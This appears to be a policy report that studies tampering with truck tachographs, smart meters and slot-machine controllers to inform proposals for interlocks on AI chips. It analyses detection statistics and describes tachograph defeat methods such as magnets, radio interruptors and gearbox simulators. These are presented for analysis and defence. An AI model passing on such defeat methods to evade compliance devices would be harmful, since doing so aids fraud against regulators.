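# Tampering with Sealed Tachographs, Smart Meters and Slot Machines: Evidence for AI Chip Interlocks

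## The three devices, their owners and the AI chip interlock

Truck tachographs, smart electricity meters and slot-machine controllers are sealed devices that help enforce rules on their owners or users. A tachograph records how long a driver has driven, so that inspectors can enforce limits on driving hours. A smart meter measures the electricity a household must pay for. A slot-machine controller determines the outcome of each game and counts the money, so that players get the odds the regulator approved and the state gets its tax. Each device sits in the vehicle or on the premises of someone who may gain if it fails. Tampering is any deliberate act that makes such a device record falsely, stop recording or stop enforcing. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would put the owners of AI chips in the same position by requiring them to fit a device that can stop the chip from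 working.

The arrangement is older than electronics. In the late 1770s Matthew Boulton and James Watt began supplying Cornish mines with a pumping engine that burned far less coal than the engines it replaced. According to Samuel Smiles's biography, *Lives of Boulton and Watt*, the mine owners usually paid for the engine and then owed the partners one-third of the value of the fuel it saved. The two sides calculated the saving from the number of strokes the engine made, so Watt attached a locked clockwork counter to the main beam. The Science Museum Group's *Watt's engine counter and framed diagram* describes a surviving counter, a locked box containing a pendulum that drives a row of counting wheels as the beam rocks. Ross Anderson (2020) writes in *Monitoring and Metering*, a chapter of his security engineering textbook, that Watt's inspectors periodically read a sealed counter of revolutions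 and billed the customer, though the counters on the Cornish pumping engines recorded strokes.

The mine owners are said to have objected that the counter counted short strokes the same as full ones, a complaint about measurement that even a perfect lock would not have prevented. The counter also could not make anyone pay. In the 1790s several Cornish mines stopped paying in the hope that the courts would strike down Watt's patent, and The National Archives' *Legal Records* show the firm pursuing some of them through two courts. For the engine at Chacewater, the parties had agreed on a flat fee, which gives a customer no reason to tamper with a counter. The fee was £700 a year, against a coal saving of more than £2,400.

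The temptation can be put as a sum. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011) takes one from the economist Gary Becker's theory of crime:

$$E(u) = (1-p)u - pP - c$$

Here *u* is the benefit of breaking the rule, *p* the probability of detection, *P* the harm to the offender of getting caught, and *c* the cost of tampering, which the offender incurs whether or not they are caught. On this account, tampering is worth it whenever the total is above zero. Seals and encryption raise *c*, inspection raises *p*, and penalties raise *P*. The Commission thought that policy could do little about *u*, which is large in road haulage because staff make up 30 to 40 percent of a firm's operating costs, so a firm that overworks its drivers can undercut one that does not.

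### Inside the three devices

The tachograph's motion sensor, screwed into the gearbox housing, detects the turning of a part inside to measure whether the truck is moving and how fast. A four-wire cable powers the sensor and carries its data to the vehicle unit, the recorder in the cab. The vehicle unit reads the driver's card and stores, displays and prints the driver's activities. Older, analogue tachographs scratched a speed trace onto a disc of waxed paper. The EU made digital tachographs compulsory in vehicles registered after 1 May 2006.

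Four kinds of smart card work with the digital tachograph. Each driver has a personal card that holds at least 28 days of records, while the vehicle unit can hold a year's. The company card lets a haulage firm download its own data. Police and vehicle inspectors have control cards, which give them access to the data stored on the vehicle unit and the driver cards. The workshop card, valid for a year, lets an approved mechanic fit and calibrate the equipment. As Anderson explains, a new vehicle unit accepts the first motion sensor that sends it a secret key, then takes encrypted data only from that sensor. To replace the sensor, a mechanic uses a workshop card to wipe the stored key, and the vehicle unit keeps a permanent log of the change.

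Two later additions give the recorder other data to compare with the gearbox signal. Vehicles registered from 2012 need a second, independent source of motion data. The smart tachograph, which new vehicles have had to carry since June 2019, adds satellite positioning and a short-range radio link that lets roadside inspectors read data from a moving truck.

A smart meter is more compact than a tachograph, whose sensor sits under the truck at the far end of a cable from the recorder, with the whole cable within the owner's reach. The meter's sensors are inside its case, where they measure the current flowing into the building and the voltage of the supply. A metering chip multiplies the two many times a second and adds up the results to get the energy used in kilowatt-hours. A communications module sends the totals to the utility's server, by radio or along the power line, and receives commands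 from it. Many meters also contain a remote switch that can cut off the building's supply. European smart meters typically record consumption every half hour, according to *Smart meter security*, a 2011 survey by Anderson and Fuloria, so a utility that collected every reading would receive 48 a day from each home.

In a slot machine, the sensitive part is the game board, which carries the processor and the software that decide each outcome. Regulators require it to sit in a locked compartment inside the locked cabinet. *Logic Box*, a rule of the Alcohol and Gaming Commission of Ontario (AGCO), requires the compartment to hold the game logic, the memory and the communication interfaces, and to have a key that opens nothing else and an electronic switch that detects opening. The Oklahoma Administrative Code's *Logic compartment* contains a similar requirement. AGCO's *Part A* also requires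 that cutting a switch's wires or breaking the switch trigger the same "door open" alert as opening the door, so a lost signal is treated as an alarm. On an early electronic tachograph, by contrast, losing the motion sensor's signal looked the same as the truck being parked.

The data leave the machine through an interface board. In the Australian state of Victoria, this board connects every operating machine to a central monitoring system, a network that a regulator or its contractor uses to read gaming machines remotely. According to Puerto Rico's gaming regulator, the Comisión de Juegos (2022), data usually pass from the machine to its interface, then to a data collector that serves several machines, and then through a front-end processor to the servers and their databases.

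### Recording and blocking

Most of this equipment only records. A tachograph does not stop a driver from spending an eleventh hour at the wheel. It leaves evidence, and the rule is enforced later if an inspector reads the record and a court or an agency acts on it. An interlock, by contrast, blocks a machine from working unless a condition is met.

Trucks also have an interlock, a speed limiter required by European law, which takes its speed reading from the tachograph and holds the truck below a set speed. This link gives a driver who only wants to go faster a reason to interfere with the record of working hours. A driver who tampers with the tachograph to hide working hours may also disable the limiter. Anderson calls this a design error because it creates several motives for tampering with the same device, and considers it too entrenched to undo.

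The prepayment electricity meter is the interlock with the longest record in ordinary homes. The customer buys a token, often a 20-digit number, that contains an encrypted instruction for one meter to release a set amount of electricity. When the credit runs out, the meter cuts the supply. By December 2019 about 68 million meters in 98 countries used the main standard for such tokens, which grew out of South Africa's programme to electrify its townships in the 1990s. If a smart meter has a remote switch, the utility can turn it from a recorder into a prepayment meter with a command. This was much of the appeal of smart meters for the Italian utility ENEL, which began installing them in 2001. Gangsters in southern Italy had been threatening the staff it sent to disconnect people who did not pay.

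Some video lottery networks disable a terminal that loses contact with the central system, which makes the terminal a true interlock. Plenty of other networked gaming machines are not interlocks. Puerto Rico's standard covers messages from the machine to the monitoring system but, apart from ticket validation, leaves out messages in the other direction, which fits a recorder. Victoria relies partly on venues to block machines. Under the state regulator's guidance, VGCCC's *Check security seals on gaming machines*, a venue that finds a broken seal should take the machine out of play, call the monitoring contractor and wait for a technician. The venue loses the machine's takings while it waits.

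The difference affects how much an interlock can achieve and how much harm it does when it fails. A broken recorder leaves a gap in a file, but a broken interlock can stop a truck or cut off a home's electricity. Its designers therefore have to decide whether a fault should leave the machine running or shut it down. If a fault leaves it running, the owner has a reason to fake one. A remote switch also creates a new target. Anderson and Fuloria warned that an off switch in every home would let a capable attacker black out a country by computer, without bombing its power stations. They did not expect the attacker to need the utility's keys, because the systems for software upgrades, tariffs and billing had weak points to exploit.

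### Tamper-evident and tamper-resistant

All three industries use two kinds of protection. A tamper-evident device is designed so that opening or altering it leaves a trace an inspector can find, and a tamper-resistant one so that doing this is difficult or destroys what the device protects. The wire-and-lead seal on a motion sensor is tamper-evident, since anyone with pliers can cut it but the cut is meant to show. The chip in a driver card is tamper-resistant, because its keys have to stay secret from the person who carries the card. The slot machine's logic box has some of both, with a lock to slow an intruder and a switch to report the opening.

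Evidence of tampering is useful only if someone looks for it. The European Commission admitted that roadside inspectors have trouble even seeing a truck's motion sensor, because it is hard to reach, and that a visual check is more practical in a workshop. American utilities faced a similar problem in the 1930s, when many customers began cheating their meters. The industry added wired lead seals and had the National Electric Code changed so that meters went on the outside of houses, where utility staff could read and check them without asking to come in. Moving the meters may well have been more useful than adding the seals, because staff could look for tampering whenever they read a meter.

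### Who owns, fits and seals them

Haulage firms, householders and gaming venues do not normally install the devices used to make them follow the rules. The table shows who usually does what, though this varies by country and, for gaming machines, by regulator.

| | Tachograph | Smart meter | Slot machine and interface board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns it | The haulage or coach firm, as part of the vehicle | Usually the utility: the network operator or the energy retailer | The venue, or a company that places machines in venues; the monitoring contractor often supplies the board |
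| Pays for it | The firm; drivers commonly pay for their own cards | The utility, which recovers the cost through bills | The machine's owner, with monitoring paid for by fees or out of gaming revenue |
| Installs it | The truck maker or an approved workshop | The utility's staff or contractor | Licensed technicians |
| Seals it | An approved workshop | The utility's staff or contractor | Licensed technicians |
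| Inspects it | Police and vehicle inspectors, at the roadside and at the firm's premises; workshops at calibration | The utility, on site and through remote alerts | Venue staff, the monitoring contractor and the regulator |

The meter differs from the other devices in the first row. The householder has the motive to tamper, but the utility owns the meter and loses money when it reads low, so the utility has its own reason to look for tampering. In Anderson's view, historical accident determined which electricity company owns the meter, but this has had large practical effects. Where the network operator owned the meters, as in Spain, a contractor could replace a whole street's at a time, and the Spanish utilities jointly bought the hardware for under €50 a meter. Where competing retailers owned them, the work went house by house. In Ontario, which had 73 local distributors, the largest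 spent more than $500 a meter, including the supporting systems.

The truck is a harder case, because the firm that owns the tachograph also gains from a false record. In 2011 only the EU's roughly 9,000 approved workshops could legally calibrate and seal the equipment. But the haulage firm chooses and pays the workshop, and some countries at that time even let haulage firms run their own, a practice the European Commission favoured banning. Victoria similarly allows only technicians with a gaming industry licence to install, repair or replace a slot machine's interface board. VGCCC also encourages venues to check that the seal is on properly, which is sensible housekeeping but weak enforcement, because it relies on the supervised party to report on itself.

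The devices also differ in whether they were factory-fitted or retrofitted. New trucks came with digital tachographs, but for years nobody had to replace the analogue ones in older trucks, so the change was slow. At the end of 2010, more than four years after the digital version became compulsory in new vehicles, it was in about 1.5 million of the roughly six million vehicles with tachographs. A dishonest firm could run one truck of each kind and split a driver's hours between card and paper. The EU later set dates for replacing certain older units in trucks already on the road. Smart meters were mostly retrofits that replaced working meters in homes, which takes time even with government backing. Britain planned to replace 80 percent of its meters by the end of 2020, but the National Audit Office reported at the end of 2018 that 12.5 million had been replaced and 39 million remained. Slot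 machines combine the two approaches, with a logic box that the manufacturer builds into the cabinet and an interface board that a technician can add or replace later.

### The AI chip interlock

An AI chip interlock would be a device in or next to a specialised processor used to train and run large AI models. It would block the processor from working, or from working at full speed, unless a condition is met. That might be a valid licence that somebody has to renew every few weeks, or proof that the chip is still in the country to which the maker was allowed to sell it. A manufacturer could build the interlock into new chips. Chips already in data centres would need a retrofit, probably inside a secure enclosure, meaning a tamper-evident or tamper-resistant housing around the chip or server and its interlock.

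AI chip interlocks have no long history of use by owners who don't want them, so people look to tachographs, smart meters and slot machines for evidence. Laboratory tests can show whether a skilled team can break a given design, but not how many owners would try, whether the technicians who fit the seals would take bribes, or how long a regulator would go on trusting false readings. For the older devices, there is evidence on these questions from decades of court cases, inspection statistics and product recalls. The tachograph is probably the nearest match on ownership, since a company required to fit an interlock would own the chip, house it and profit from whatever the interlock was meant to prevent. The prepayment meter is a better guide to the blocking itself.

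## How often tampering is found, and why the true rate is unknown

Anyone deciding whether to rely on a sealed device would want to know the prevalence of tampering, which is the share of devices in use that somebody has tampered with. Inspectors report a detection rate instead, which is the share of inspected devices or records in which they find an offence. The detection rate can easily be five times the prevalence or a fifth of it, because inspectors rarely choose what to inspect at random and they miss some tampering. Published detection rates for tachographs, meters and gaming machines range from about 3 percent to 75 percent. Much of that spread probably comes from whom the inspectors chose and what they counted as an offence.

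### Trucks

In 2011 the European Commission acknowledged that it had no historical figures on tachograph fraud. Member states had to submit enforcement statistics every two years, but until 2008 the reporting form was too vague to be much use. The best available count was about 300,000 recording-equipment offences in nine million roadside checks during 2007 and 2008. The Commission concluded from this that tachographs were being misused or manipulated in 3 percent of the trucks checked. The count doesn't establish that, because an inspector can record several offences on one truck and police can stop the same truck twice. In the Commission's later statistics, the recording-equipment category also includes equipment that has malfunctioned, and the earlier count may have included it too.

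A second set of figures gave a similar result. Using 2009 data from Euro Contrôle Route, an association of European road inspection bodies, the Commission calculated that 9 percent of vehicles checked were breaking the rules on driving time or tachographs. About a quarter of those, or a little over 2 percent of all vehicles checked, were breaking the tachograph rules. These offences ranged from driving without a card to physically altering the equipment.

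The British figure is much higher. Police and inspection associations told the Commission informally that the UK authorities found fraud or manipulation in 10 to 20 percent of their roadside checks. The Commission did not report how many checks this covered or how the authorities chose which trucks to stop. If they mostly stopped trucks they already suspected, the rate could be this high even if tampering were no more common in the UK than in neighbouring countries.

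For its calculations, the Commission assumed that 5 percent of the fleet was breaking the driving-time and tachograph rules taken together, and 2 percent the tachograph rules. It roughly halved the roadside rate to get 5 percent, because it assumed that the rate among trucks inspectors stop is about twice the rate in the whole fleet. It cut the tachograph figure by much less, because many tachograph offences go unnoticed at the roadside. It then converted the two percentages into 180,000 and 45,000 vehicles.

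The figures of 180,000 and 45,000 don't follow from the 5 and 2 percent rates. About six million vehicles have tachographs, so 5 percent is 300,000 and 2 percent is 120,000. No single fleet size gives both figures, since 180,000 is 5 percent of 3.6 million and 45,000 is 2 percent of 2.25 million. Both may be left over from an earlier set of assumptions, because 180,000 is 3 percent of six million and 45,000 is a quarter of 180,000. The 2 percent rate is itself an assumption, and it corresponds to 120,000 trucks.

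More recent counts are larger and more detailed, but they reveal little about how common tampering is. Inspectors found 3.03 million offences in 2021 and 2022, according to the European Commission's regular report on how member states enforce the driving-time rules, *implementation in 2021-2022 of Regulation (EC) No 561/2006* (2024). About 364,000 of these, or 12 percent, involved recording equipment. According to a footnote, that category includes equipment that functions incorrectly as well as misuse and manipulation, so it counts drivers with broken recorders together with drivers who have defeat devices.

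The accompanying staff paper, the European Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2024), gives separate figures for roadside checks. Incorrect functioning accounted for 6 percent of roadside offences, and misuse or manipulation for another 6 percent. There were about 1.53 million roadside offences, so inspectors found about 92,000 cases of misuse or manipulation in the 3.56 million vehicles they stopped, or 2.6 per 100 vehicles. The same calculation for 2019-2020 gives 1.3, so the recorded rate doubled in two years.

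Even the narrower category of misuse and manipulation includes more than tampering with the sealed equipment. In 2011 police and inspection associations estimated that about 40 percent of tachograph fraud involved driver cards, and that magnets and other devices acting on the motion sensor's signal made up around 30 percent of tachograph offences. If that 30 percent share still roughly holds for misuse and manipulation, inspectors are finding interference with the sensor in slightly under 1 percent of the trucks they stop.

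The longer trend depends heavily on one country. The European Parliament's *Road transport* (2018), a summary of the Commission's report for 2015-2016, gives recording equipment 11 percent of 3.46 million offences, up from 10 percent of 3.3 million in the previous two years. Dividing by the number of drivers' working days that inspectors checked gives these rates:

| Period | Recording-equipment offences | Working days checked | Offences per 1,000 days |
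|---|---|---|---|
| 2013-2014 | about 330,000 | 151 million | 2.2 |
| 2015-2016 | about 381,000 | 131.7 million | 2.9 |
| 2019-2020 | about 203,000 | 108.9 million | 1.9 |
| 2021-2022 | about 364,000 | 111.7 million | 3.3 |

The jump in the last row is mostly the result of a change in how the Netherlands inspects. It comes from inspections at haulage firms' premises, where equipment offences rose from 26,926 to 192,810. The European Commission reported that Dutch inspectors had moved much of their work to premises, where they found 16.8 offences for every 100 working days checked, 53 percent of them concerning recording equipment. That works out to about 155,000 Dutch equipment offences, four-fifths of the EU total at premises. Without them, the 2021-2022 rate is about 1.9 per 1,000 days, as it was two years earlier.

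The Commission had drawn a firmer conclusion from the 2015-2016 data. Manipulation offences had risen relative to other roadside offences, and it took this as a sign that the EU needed the smart tachograph as soon as possible. It may well have been right about the need, but the share of manipulation offences can rise because other offences fall, and total roadside offences had fallen by 3 percent.

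Differences between countries are too large to reflect how drivers behave. In 2021-2022, inspectors found 0.08 offences of all kinds per 100 working days in Latvia and 12.40 in Cyprus. Latvia's rate had been about 16 in 2015-2016. Slovenia's roadside rate rose from 2.69 to 44.67 in a single reporting period, while the number of working days it checked fell by almost half. Romania checked 21.3 percent of all working days, by far the highest share in the EU, and found only 0.18 offences per 100. Romania and Slovenia both reported having no equipment for analysing tachograph records, so a lack of equipment alone does not explain Romania's low rate.

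National figures for manipulation are no steadier. Misuse and manipulation made up 39 percent of roadside offences in Malta, the highest share the Commission singled out, but Malta stopped only 22 vehicles in two years, and the share amounts to about nine offences. The Dutch share, 35 percent, comes from a much larger sample. It amounts to roughly 1,700 offences in 26,874 vehicles, or 6.5 per 100 vehicles, two and a half times the EU average. The figures don't show whether trucks on Dutch roads have more manipulated tachographs or Dutch inspectors are better at finding them.

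The lack of a known rate recently weakened the case for new search powers in Sweden. The government wanted to let police and civilian vehicle inspectors search a truck, and let police search its driver, where they had reason to suspect serious misuse such as driving on somebody else's card. Lagrådet, the Council on Legislation, reviews draft laws before they go to parliament. In its opinion of 19 March 2026, *Kraftfullare åtgärder mot manipulation och allvarligt missbruk av färdskrivare*, the council noted that the government had given no details of how common manipulation and misuse are, or of whether they are increasing. Swedish law permits such searches only as far as they are necessary for their purpose, and without those details the council could not weigh the public interest against the intrusion. It advised against the search powers, partly for this reason and partly because police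 can already search when they suspect an offence that carries a prison sentence. Sweden, like every member state, sends the Commission counts of the offences its inspectors find, but those counts would not have shown how common manipulation and misuse are or whether they are increasing.

### Meters

The highest rate of tampering found in any of the three devices comes from Cyprus. Enlit's trade-press article *Meter tampering* reports that inspectors there examined 3,177 electricity meters in 2008 and found that customers had tampered with 2,373 of them, or 75 percent. These were largely older meters, which the Cyprus Electricity Authority later began to replace with prepayment models containing anti-tamper modules, so the figure is weak evidence about smart meters. It also cannot be applied to the whole island, because the auditor general, Chrystalla Giorgatzi, later put the share of altered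 meters at a third. Utilities generally send inspectors to accounts that already look suspicious, and the 75 percent rate suggests that the Cypriot utility did too.

In Britain, by contrast, the number of detected cases looks too low. Enlit reported about 25,000 cases of electricity theft a year, alongside an estimate that theft costs as much as £500 million a year, or £20 for every household that pays its bill. That works out to up to £20,000 a case, far more than a home's annual electricity bill. Illegal cannabis farms, which by one estimate use a third of the stolen electricity, would raise the average, but the gap is still hard to explain unless most theft goes undetected or the £500 million estimate is too high.

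The second British number comes from a different kind of measurement, which includes losses from tampered meters whether or not anyone inspects them. An electricity company can meter what it sends to a district, then subtract the total on its customers' meters and the energy the wires lose as heat. The remainder is its non-technical losses, the electricity it delivered but did not bill because of theft, tampering or error. Nobody can do the same for trucks, because there is no independent total of hours driven to compare with the hours on the tachographs.

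Non-technical losses are also an imperfect measure of tampering. They are measured in kilowatt-hours, so a few large thieves look the same as many small ones. They include billing mistakes and bypasses, in which people take electricity from the line before it reaches a meter. They are calculated by subtracting the loss in the wires, which is usually an engineer's estimate, so any error in that estimate changes the result. Comparing losses before and after a utility installs smart meters doesn't isolate the effect on tampering, because a rollout also replaces worn meters that run slow and sends a technician to every address. Losses could fall for those reasons even if the new meters were as easy to defeat as the old ones.

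### Gaming machines

Italy has an estimate of this second type for gambling. In 2007 a government inquiry under the junior minister Alfiero Grandi estimated that around 200,000 slot machines were operating without a connection to the central monitoring system. About 200,000 machines were connected and active in 2006, so by the inquiry's own numbers about half were unconnected. The parliamentary anti-mafia commission later repeated these findings but said that two-thirds of the machines were unconnected.

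The two-thirds figure probably comes from the amount of money played. Players put about €15.4 billion into Italy's machines in 2006 according to the state monopolies administration, and €43.5 billion according to the Guardia di Finanza, the financial police. The difference, €28.1 billion, is 65 percent of the police estimate. Some of it went through machines that weren't connected to the monitoring system, which is a bypass, because the system was working but the gambling took place outside it. Some may have gone through connected machines that under-reported their takings, which is tampering. The estimate of total takings doesn't show how much of the difference came from each.

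The official register was not a reliable denominator for a tampering rate either, because operators had partly made up the number of machines in it. They had listed about 40,000 machines as being in storage, and the inquiry noted that these could equally have been in bars, taking money without a connection. One company had registered about 27,000 machines at a single public venue in Sicily on the same date.

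In 2010, when about 350,000 machines were in operation, inspectors checked 100,000 and seized 5,300 of them, or 5.3 percent. This does not show a fall from the 50 percent estimated a few years earlier, because that estimate included machines the state had no record of, while the 2010 figure counts only seizures among the machines inspectors checked. Inspectors can also seize a machine for a missing permit, or pass one that has been altered. The Commissione antimafia reported that in one investigation in Rome, the machines had the right papers and were connected to the network, so they passed a formal check, but they transmitted false takings.

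The Guardia di Finanza selected operators using risk indices, and a new database ranked machines by how far their average daily takings over a quarter fell below the norm for their part of the country. Takings in the most suspicious group were more than 40 percent below the norm. Targeting suspicious machines is a sensible way to find tampering, but the resulting detection rate can't be used to estimate how common tampering is among machines in general.

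The table sets the main rates side by side.

| Device, place and period | What was counted | Out of | How cases were chosen | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tachographs, EU, 2007-2008 | About 300,000 recording-equipment offences | 9 million roadside checks | Routine stops mixed with suspicion | 3 per 100 checks |
| Tachographs, UK, before 2011 | Fraud or manipulation | Not given | Not given | 10-20% of checks |
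| Tachographs, EU, 2021-2022 | About 92,000 cases of misuse or manipulation | 3.56 million vehicles stopped | Routine stops, suspicion and risk ratings | 2.6 per 100 vehicles |
| Meters, Cyprus, 2008 | 2,373 tampered meters | 3,177 inspected | Not given, probably suspicion | 75% |
| Gaming machines, Italy, 2006 | About 200,000 unconnected machines | About 400,000 machines | An estimate, with no sample | About 50% |
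| Gaming machines, Italy, 2010 | 5,300 seizures | 100,000 machines checked | At least partly by risk indices | 5.3% |

### What selection does to a detection rate

Suppose a country has 1,000 trucks and 20 of them, or 2 percent, have a tampered tachograph. Inspectors stop one in ten of the honest trucks, which makes 98. They are good at spotting suspicious trucks, so they stop tampered ones five times as often, or ten of the 20. Of the 108 trucks they stop, 9.3 percent are tampered. Tampering is hard to see, so the inspectors recognise only half of these cases. They report five cases in 108 stops, a detection rate of 4.6 percent, which is more than twice the true prevalence.

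Now suppose the inspectors stop trucks at random and still recognise half the tampering. To report the same 4.6 percent, they would need a fleet in which about 9 percent of trucks were tampered. Two countries could therefore publish identical figures when one had more than four times as much tampering as the other. In general,

$$d = \frac{r\,s\,q}{s\,q + (1 - q)}$$

where *d* is the detection rate, *q* the prevalence, *s* how many times likelier inspectors are to stop a tampered truck than an honest one, and *r* the share of tampered trucks they recognise once they have stopped them. Choosing well makes *d* larger than *q*, and missing things makes it smaller. Solving for *q* gives

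$$q = \frac{d}{r\,s - d(s - 1)}$$

which needs values for *r* and *s* that hardly any inspectorate publishes. The table applies it to the EU's 3 percent from 2007-2008, generously treating every offence as one tampered truck.

| | Inspectors recognise all tampering | They recognise half | They recognise a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random stops | 3.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| Tampered trucks twice as likely to be stopped | 1.5% | 3.1% | 8.1% |
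| Tampered trucks five times as likely to be stopped | 0.6% | 1.3% | 3.4% |

All of these cases are plausible, and they give estimates from 0.6 to 15 percent. The formula also leaves out false alarms. If inspectors record some trucks that nobody tampered with as offenders, because a sensor failed or a seal broke by accident, the true rate is lower than the formula gives. When tampering is at a few percent, even a small rate of false alarms could make up a large share of the recorded cases.

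In 2011 the European Commission noted that inspectors may use their experience to pick suspicious trucks, but thought this was balanced by the bias being known and by a legal duty to carry out checks without discrimination. This is not very convincing, because one can know that a bias exists without knowing its size, and the directive that contains the duty also requires member states to give firms risk ratings and check the risky ones more closely.

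The Commission's estimate that 2 percent of trucks are tampered with implies that inspectors recognise between half and three-quarters of the offending trucks they check. This follows if tampered trucks are twice as likely to be checked, the ratio the Commission used for driving-time offences, and if between 2 and 3 percent of checks uncover a tachograph offence. That recognition rate is plausible when a driver has no card in the slot, but it seems optimistic when a device is hidden near the gearbox, where roadside inspectors can hardly see. If inspectors recognise closer to a fifth of offending trucks, the 2 percent estimate is too low by a factor of three or four.

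The Cypriot meter data allow the reverse calculation, from the detection rate to how well inspectors chose their targets. If a third of all meters had been altered and inspectors recognised every altered meter they examined, a detection rate of 75 percent means they were about six times as likely to visit an altered meter as an unaltered one. This figure is rough because the auditor general's estimate of the altered share came some years after the inspections, but it is close to the fivefold ratio in the truck example.

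Selection also makes trends hard to interpret. *Sharp increase in driving offences over 2025* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Belgium's mobility ministry checked 20,456 lorries and buses in 2025, down from 29,190 in 2015, while the number of offences it found rose by 75 percent to 6,760. These are offences against driving-time and rest rules in general. The number per 100 checks rose from about 13 to 33. Drivers may have become much less compliant, but inspectors making fewer checks also have good reason to focus on the likeliest offenders.

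Better tools will raise detection rates in the same way. The smart tachograph's radio link helps inspectors decide which trucks to pull over, and EU law required member states to give inspectors the equipment to use it by August 2024. Only 2 percent of the vehicles inspectors stopped in 2021-2022 had a smart tachograph. As that share grows, inspectors should stop fewer trucks that haven't been tampered with, and the detection rate should rise even if no more drivers cheat. That rise would come from better targeting and would not prove that the new device was failing.

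Low rates are just as ambiguous, because different causes can produce the same statistics. Romania's 0.18 offences per 100 working days could mean that drivers behave because they expect a check, that Romania does so many checks that most inevitably fall on honest drivers, or that the checks are superficial. Deterrence is plausible, since some member states told the Commission that frequent inspections improve behaviour.

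The counts are also skewed towards crude methods. A missing driver card takes seconds to notice, whereas the European Commission considered a manipulated card much harder to detect. The same must apply to motion sensors and game boards, where a crude alteration leaves marks and a careful one may not. Police estimated that 30 percent of tachograph offences involved magnets and similar devices, but that figure describes the tampering that inspectors caught. Skilled tampering is probably a larger share of all tampering than of recorded cases.

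The EU has started to collect some of the missing information. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/907* (2026) sets out a new form on which member states will have to report how many of their checks were triggered by a firm's risk rating and how many checks found no offence. The second number will make it possible to calculate the share of checks that find an offence, instead of the number of offences per check. But the form does not separate offences found in risk-based checks from those found in other checks, so nobody will be able to compare the two hit rates and work out *s*. The form also still has only a single line for "misuse or manipulation". It applies from the 2027-2028 period, for which national reports are due by the end of September 2029, and the Commission published its report on 2021-2022 almost a year after the equivalent deadline.

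No reporting form can supply *r*, because inspectors cannot report tampering they miss. Estimating it would take a random sample of trucks, meters or machines and an examination thorough enough to find nearly all tampering, which for a truck means several hours in a workshop. A few hundred trucks would be enough to distinguish a tampering rate of 2 percent from one of 9 percent. A random sample of 500 should contain about ten tampered trucks at the lower rate and about 45 at the higher.

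## Feeding a sealed device a false signal

To find nearly all tampering, a workshop examination has to cover much more than the recorder. A tachograph's vehicle unit can have intact seals, secret keys and unaltered software and still record a driver as resting while the truck is on the motorway, because it stores whatever movement its motion sensor reports. When an inspector downloads the data, the unit adds a digital signature, which proves that the record came from that unit and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the truck was parked.

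In a tachograph, the measurement passes from the gearbox through the sensor and the cable to the recorder. Protecting one of these parts does not stop a false signal from entering at an earlier one. As the EU protected the parts nearest the recorder, people who wanted false records tampered closer to the gearbox.

### From the cable to the gearbox

Early tachographs were driven by a rotating wire, as car speedometers once were. They were hard to cheat because jamming the mechanism tended to strip the gear teeth or shear the wire. Later analogue models used a gearbox sensor that sent electrical pulses along a cable. Anderson's *On the Security of Digital Tachographs*, a study funded by the British transport department in 1997-98, reported that this change led to a tenfold rise in convictions for tampering with the supply to the instrument. Drivers stopped the pulses by short-circuiting the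 cable or loosening the sensor, so the tachograph recorded the truck as parked.

After a European regulation of 1995, armoured cables made short-circuiting less common. By then some drivers had a better defeat device, a radio-controlled interruptor hidden in the truck's wiring. The one Anderson described was a plastic cylinder falsely labelled as a voltage regulator. The driver could use a key fob to cut the recorded speed by 10 percent, by 20 percent or to zero, and then to switch the device off. Police who stopped a speeding truck and couldn't find the interruptor had trouble getting a conviction, because a sealed and apparently well-calibrated tachograph contradicted their radar. Only six of the 1,060 convictions in a British survey involved radio-controlled devices, although police intelligence suggested that their use was spreading. Other offenders fitted a switch and an extra sensor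 under the driver's seat, so they could switch the tachograph to a sensor that nothing was turning.

The digital tachograph's encrypted sensor link and one-time pairing of sensor and vehicle unit were designed to stop both methods. An interruptor cannot remove pulses from an encrypted message undetected, and the vehicle unit rejects a substitute sensor that lacks the right key. The Norwegian Public Roads Administration's *Digital tachographs* tells drivers that the unit also records attempts to tamper with the cable or install other equipment in it.

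Pairing also solved a problem with the keys. In the 1990s it was unclear how to load a different secret key into each sensor and vehicle unit when the haulage firm might be bribing the fitter. One supplier proposed putting the same key in every sensor, but anyone who extracted it once could then have imitated them all. A telephone hotline for garages was also risky, because garage staff had already abused such helplines to get unlocking codes for stolen cars. With pairing, nobody at the garage has to handle the key. The implementation was less careful than the design. According to *Monitoring and Metering*, one vehicle unit used the same error code for a newly paired sensor as for a power cut, so an inspector reading the log couldn't tell which had happened.

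Encryption protected the signal on the cable but not the sensor's input at the gearbox. The makers of interruptors brought out a box that simulates a gearbox. The driver moves the genuine sensor into the box, and a substitute sensor in the real gearbox sends the truck's actual movement to the box. The box can then reproduce all of that movement, some of it or none. The genuine sensor encrypts the false movement with the correct key, and the vehicle unit accepts it. Pairing doesn't prevent this, because the message comes from the paired sensor.

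A simpler method is to place a strong magnet near the sensor, which stops it from detecting movement, so it reports that the truck is stationary, again with correct encryption. By 2011 such products were on open sale, and popular television programmes in the Netherlands, Italy and France had explained the method. Drawing on a 2007 analysis by its Joint Research Centre, the European Commission also listed alterations to the sensor's own circuit and "exotic devices" inserted in the cable, so encryption may not have prevented all attacks through the cable either.

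These methods can leave traces. A magnet can make the recorded speed fall from 80 km/h to zero almost at once, whereas a loaded truck needs several seconds to stop. The Commission noted that inspectors can find such unrealistic decelerations in the data. This check probably works best against crude tampering.

### Magnetic resistance and a second source

*Commission Regulation (EU) No 1266/2009* (2009) sets two requirements to counter attacks on the sensor. The first is that a motion sensor must either be immune to magnetic fields or react to them in a way that makes the vehicle unit record a sensor fault. Immunity is better because the sensor keeps measuring. A recorded fault is evidence of interference, but the driving time is still missing, and an inspector has to find the fault and act on it.

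The other requirement is a second source of motion data, independent of the sensor. If the sensor reports zero speed while the other source shows movement for more than one uninterrupted minute, the vehicle unit must record a "vehicle motion conflict". The Commission did not prescribe the second source but suggested satellite positioning, positioning through the mobile phone network, or another moving part of the vehicle.

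The regulation requires the unit to record a conflict only when the sensor reports zero. If the truck is travelling at 80 km/h and the sensor reports 72, the unit may record a conflict but doesn't have to. This matters little for the rules on driving hours, since a minute at either speed counts as driving. It matters more for the speed limiter, which uses the same reading.

The regulation also keeps the conflict off the driver's card, so an inspector who reads only the card will miss it. The vehicle unit stores the longest conflict for each of the last ten days on which one occurred, and the five longest of the past year. These records should be enough to reveal repeated conflicts if somebody downloads them.

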